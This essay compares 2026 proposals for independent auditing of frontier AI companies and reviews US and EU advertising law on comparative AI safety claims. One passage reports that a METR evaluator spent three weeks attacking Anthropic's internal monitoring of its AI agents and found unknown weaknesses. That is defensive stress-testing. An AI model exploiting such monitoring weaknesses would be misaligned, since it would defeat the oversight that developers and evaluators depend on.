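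Three proposals from 2026 go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for private auditors with access to confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety claims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, calls for developers to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues focus on independent verification organisations, which would need a licence or official designation to test AI systems.

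| Issue | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Charnock and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | The developer hosts evaluators on terms agreed in advance | A fund administrator assigns the evaluator. The company can object only to a documented conflict or lack of qualifications |
| Payment | Disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company | Terms should protect the evaluator's independence, with no set payment model | Companies pay compulsory fees into a shared fund, which pays for completed work whatever the result |
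| Equity and other ties | Waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry | Staff vetting and waiting periods, mainly to protect trade secrets | No evaluators with shares in the tested company, and no selling of advice to it |
| Editorial control | The company can correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions | The evaluator has the final say, and the developer can remove only narrowly defined sensitive details | The company can respond but can't suppress or change findings |

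Researchers disagree most about how much control a company can safely keep. Kalkar and colleagues see embedded evaluators as an early sign of industry capture, because the evaluation happens largely on the developer's terms. Charnock and colleagues reply, in effect, that some risks can't be seen from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. A fully independent tester without that access would probably have missed them.

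Equal access to both products matters more for a ranking than deep access to either. An evaluator who has spent months inside Anthropic would know far more about Claude's weaknesses than about Codex's. The evaluator might find more flaws in Claude, or might know better how to set it up, so the access could skew the comparison in either direction.

The evidence on payment favours Kalkar and colleagues. Duflo and colleagues ran their own experiment and also cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But a shared fund would need a law to make companies pay, and most of the bodies that would run it don't exist yet. The industry that supplies the money could also put pressure on the fund's administrator.

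Even this proposal differs from the Gujarat system in two ways. Kalkar and colleagues would choose evaluators by expertise, and then by rotation or competition, rather than purely at random. That makes sense in a small field where few firms can test, say, both coding agents and medical advice, but it gives the administrator more room for favouritism. They would also pay evaluators for completing the agreed work, with nothing extra for finding more failures. Gujarat paid a bonus for results that agreed with a recheck, which an AI fund could also do wherever a second team can repeat the measurement.

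The sources also disagree about what an evaluator should examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a whole company's practices, while Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system. The narrower approach suits buyers of a product better. It would also rule out claims about "any of our models" when the tester has examined only three.

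The people behind these proposals have a stake too. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and compulsory auditing would probably bring testing organisations more work. That is a reason to ask what the proposals would cost, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The US state of Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire financially independent auditors every year from 2028. California created a voluntary scheme in September for approving verification organisations. Neither law appears to cover a company's published comparison with a rival, so advertising law is more relevant to such comparisons.

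### What advertising law requires

In the United States, a company that advertises its product as safer needs a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. If the company says that tests prove the claim, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1984 policy on evidence for advertising requires it to have at least the level of proof it advertises.

A rival can also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. A claim that "tests prove" a product is better is easier to challenge than a plain claim of superiority, because the rival only has to show that the tests don't prove it. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order against adverts saying that tests proved Quaker State's motor oil protected engines better. The tests had shown that the oil flowed faster when an engine started, but not that it reduced wear. An AI company would face a similar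 problem if it tested only the underlying models and then advertised that its finished product was safer.

One example in the FTC's endorsement guides involves a drug company that pays an outside organisation to study its product. Under the guides, the company should disclose the payment when it advertises the findings, even though the organisation designs and runs the study, because knowing about the payment could change how much weight people give the findings. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law but are not binding.

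Scientific publications have more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), the appeals court that decided the Castrol case rejected a lawsuit over a sponsored study that compared two lung drugs for premature babies and reported fewer deaths with the sponsor's drug. The court treated the study's conclusions as scientific opinion on a disputed question, noting that the article disclosed its methods and possible conflicts of interest. It also allowed the sponsor to quote those conclusions accurately in its marketing. It is unclear whether a comparison on an AI company's own blog would get the same treatment.

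EU Directive 2006/114/EC prohibits comparative advertising that is misleading or discredits a competitor. It requires advertisers to compare products that meet the same needs, and to compare them objectively on features that are relevant, verifiable and representative. A test limited to the threat category in which the sponsor does best might fail the requirement for representative features.

The requirement that comparisons be verifiable could be a bigger obstacle for AI companies. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where to find those details easily. National courts and authorities can also demand evidence for factual claims. A company that kept all its attacks secret might struggle to satisfy these rules, though a court could perhaps inspect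 the attacks in confidence.

The FTC has applied US law to exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. According to the FTC, Workado had developed the detector only for academic writing.

An earlier case, against Evolv Technologies, is closer to a safety comparison. Evolv sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other venues. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of making unsupported claims, including that AI made its scanners more accurate than traditional metal detectors. The FTC also alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv settled, so no court decided whether its claims were false, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts.
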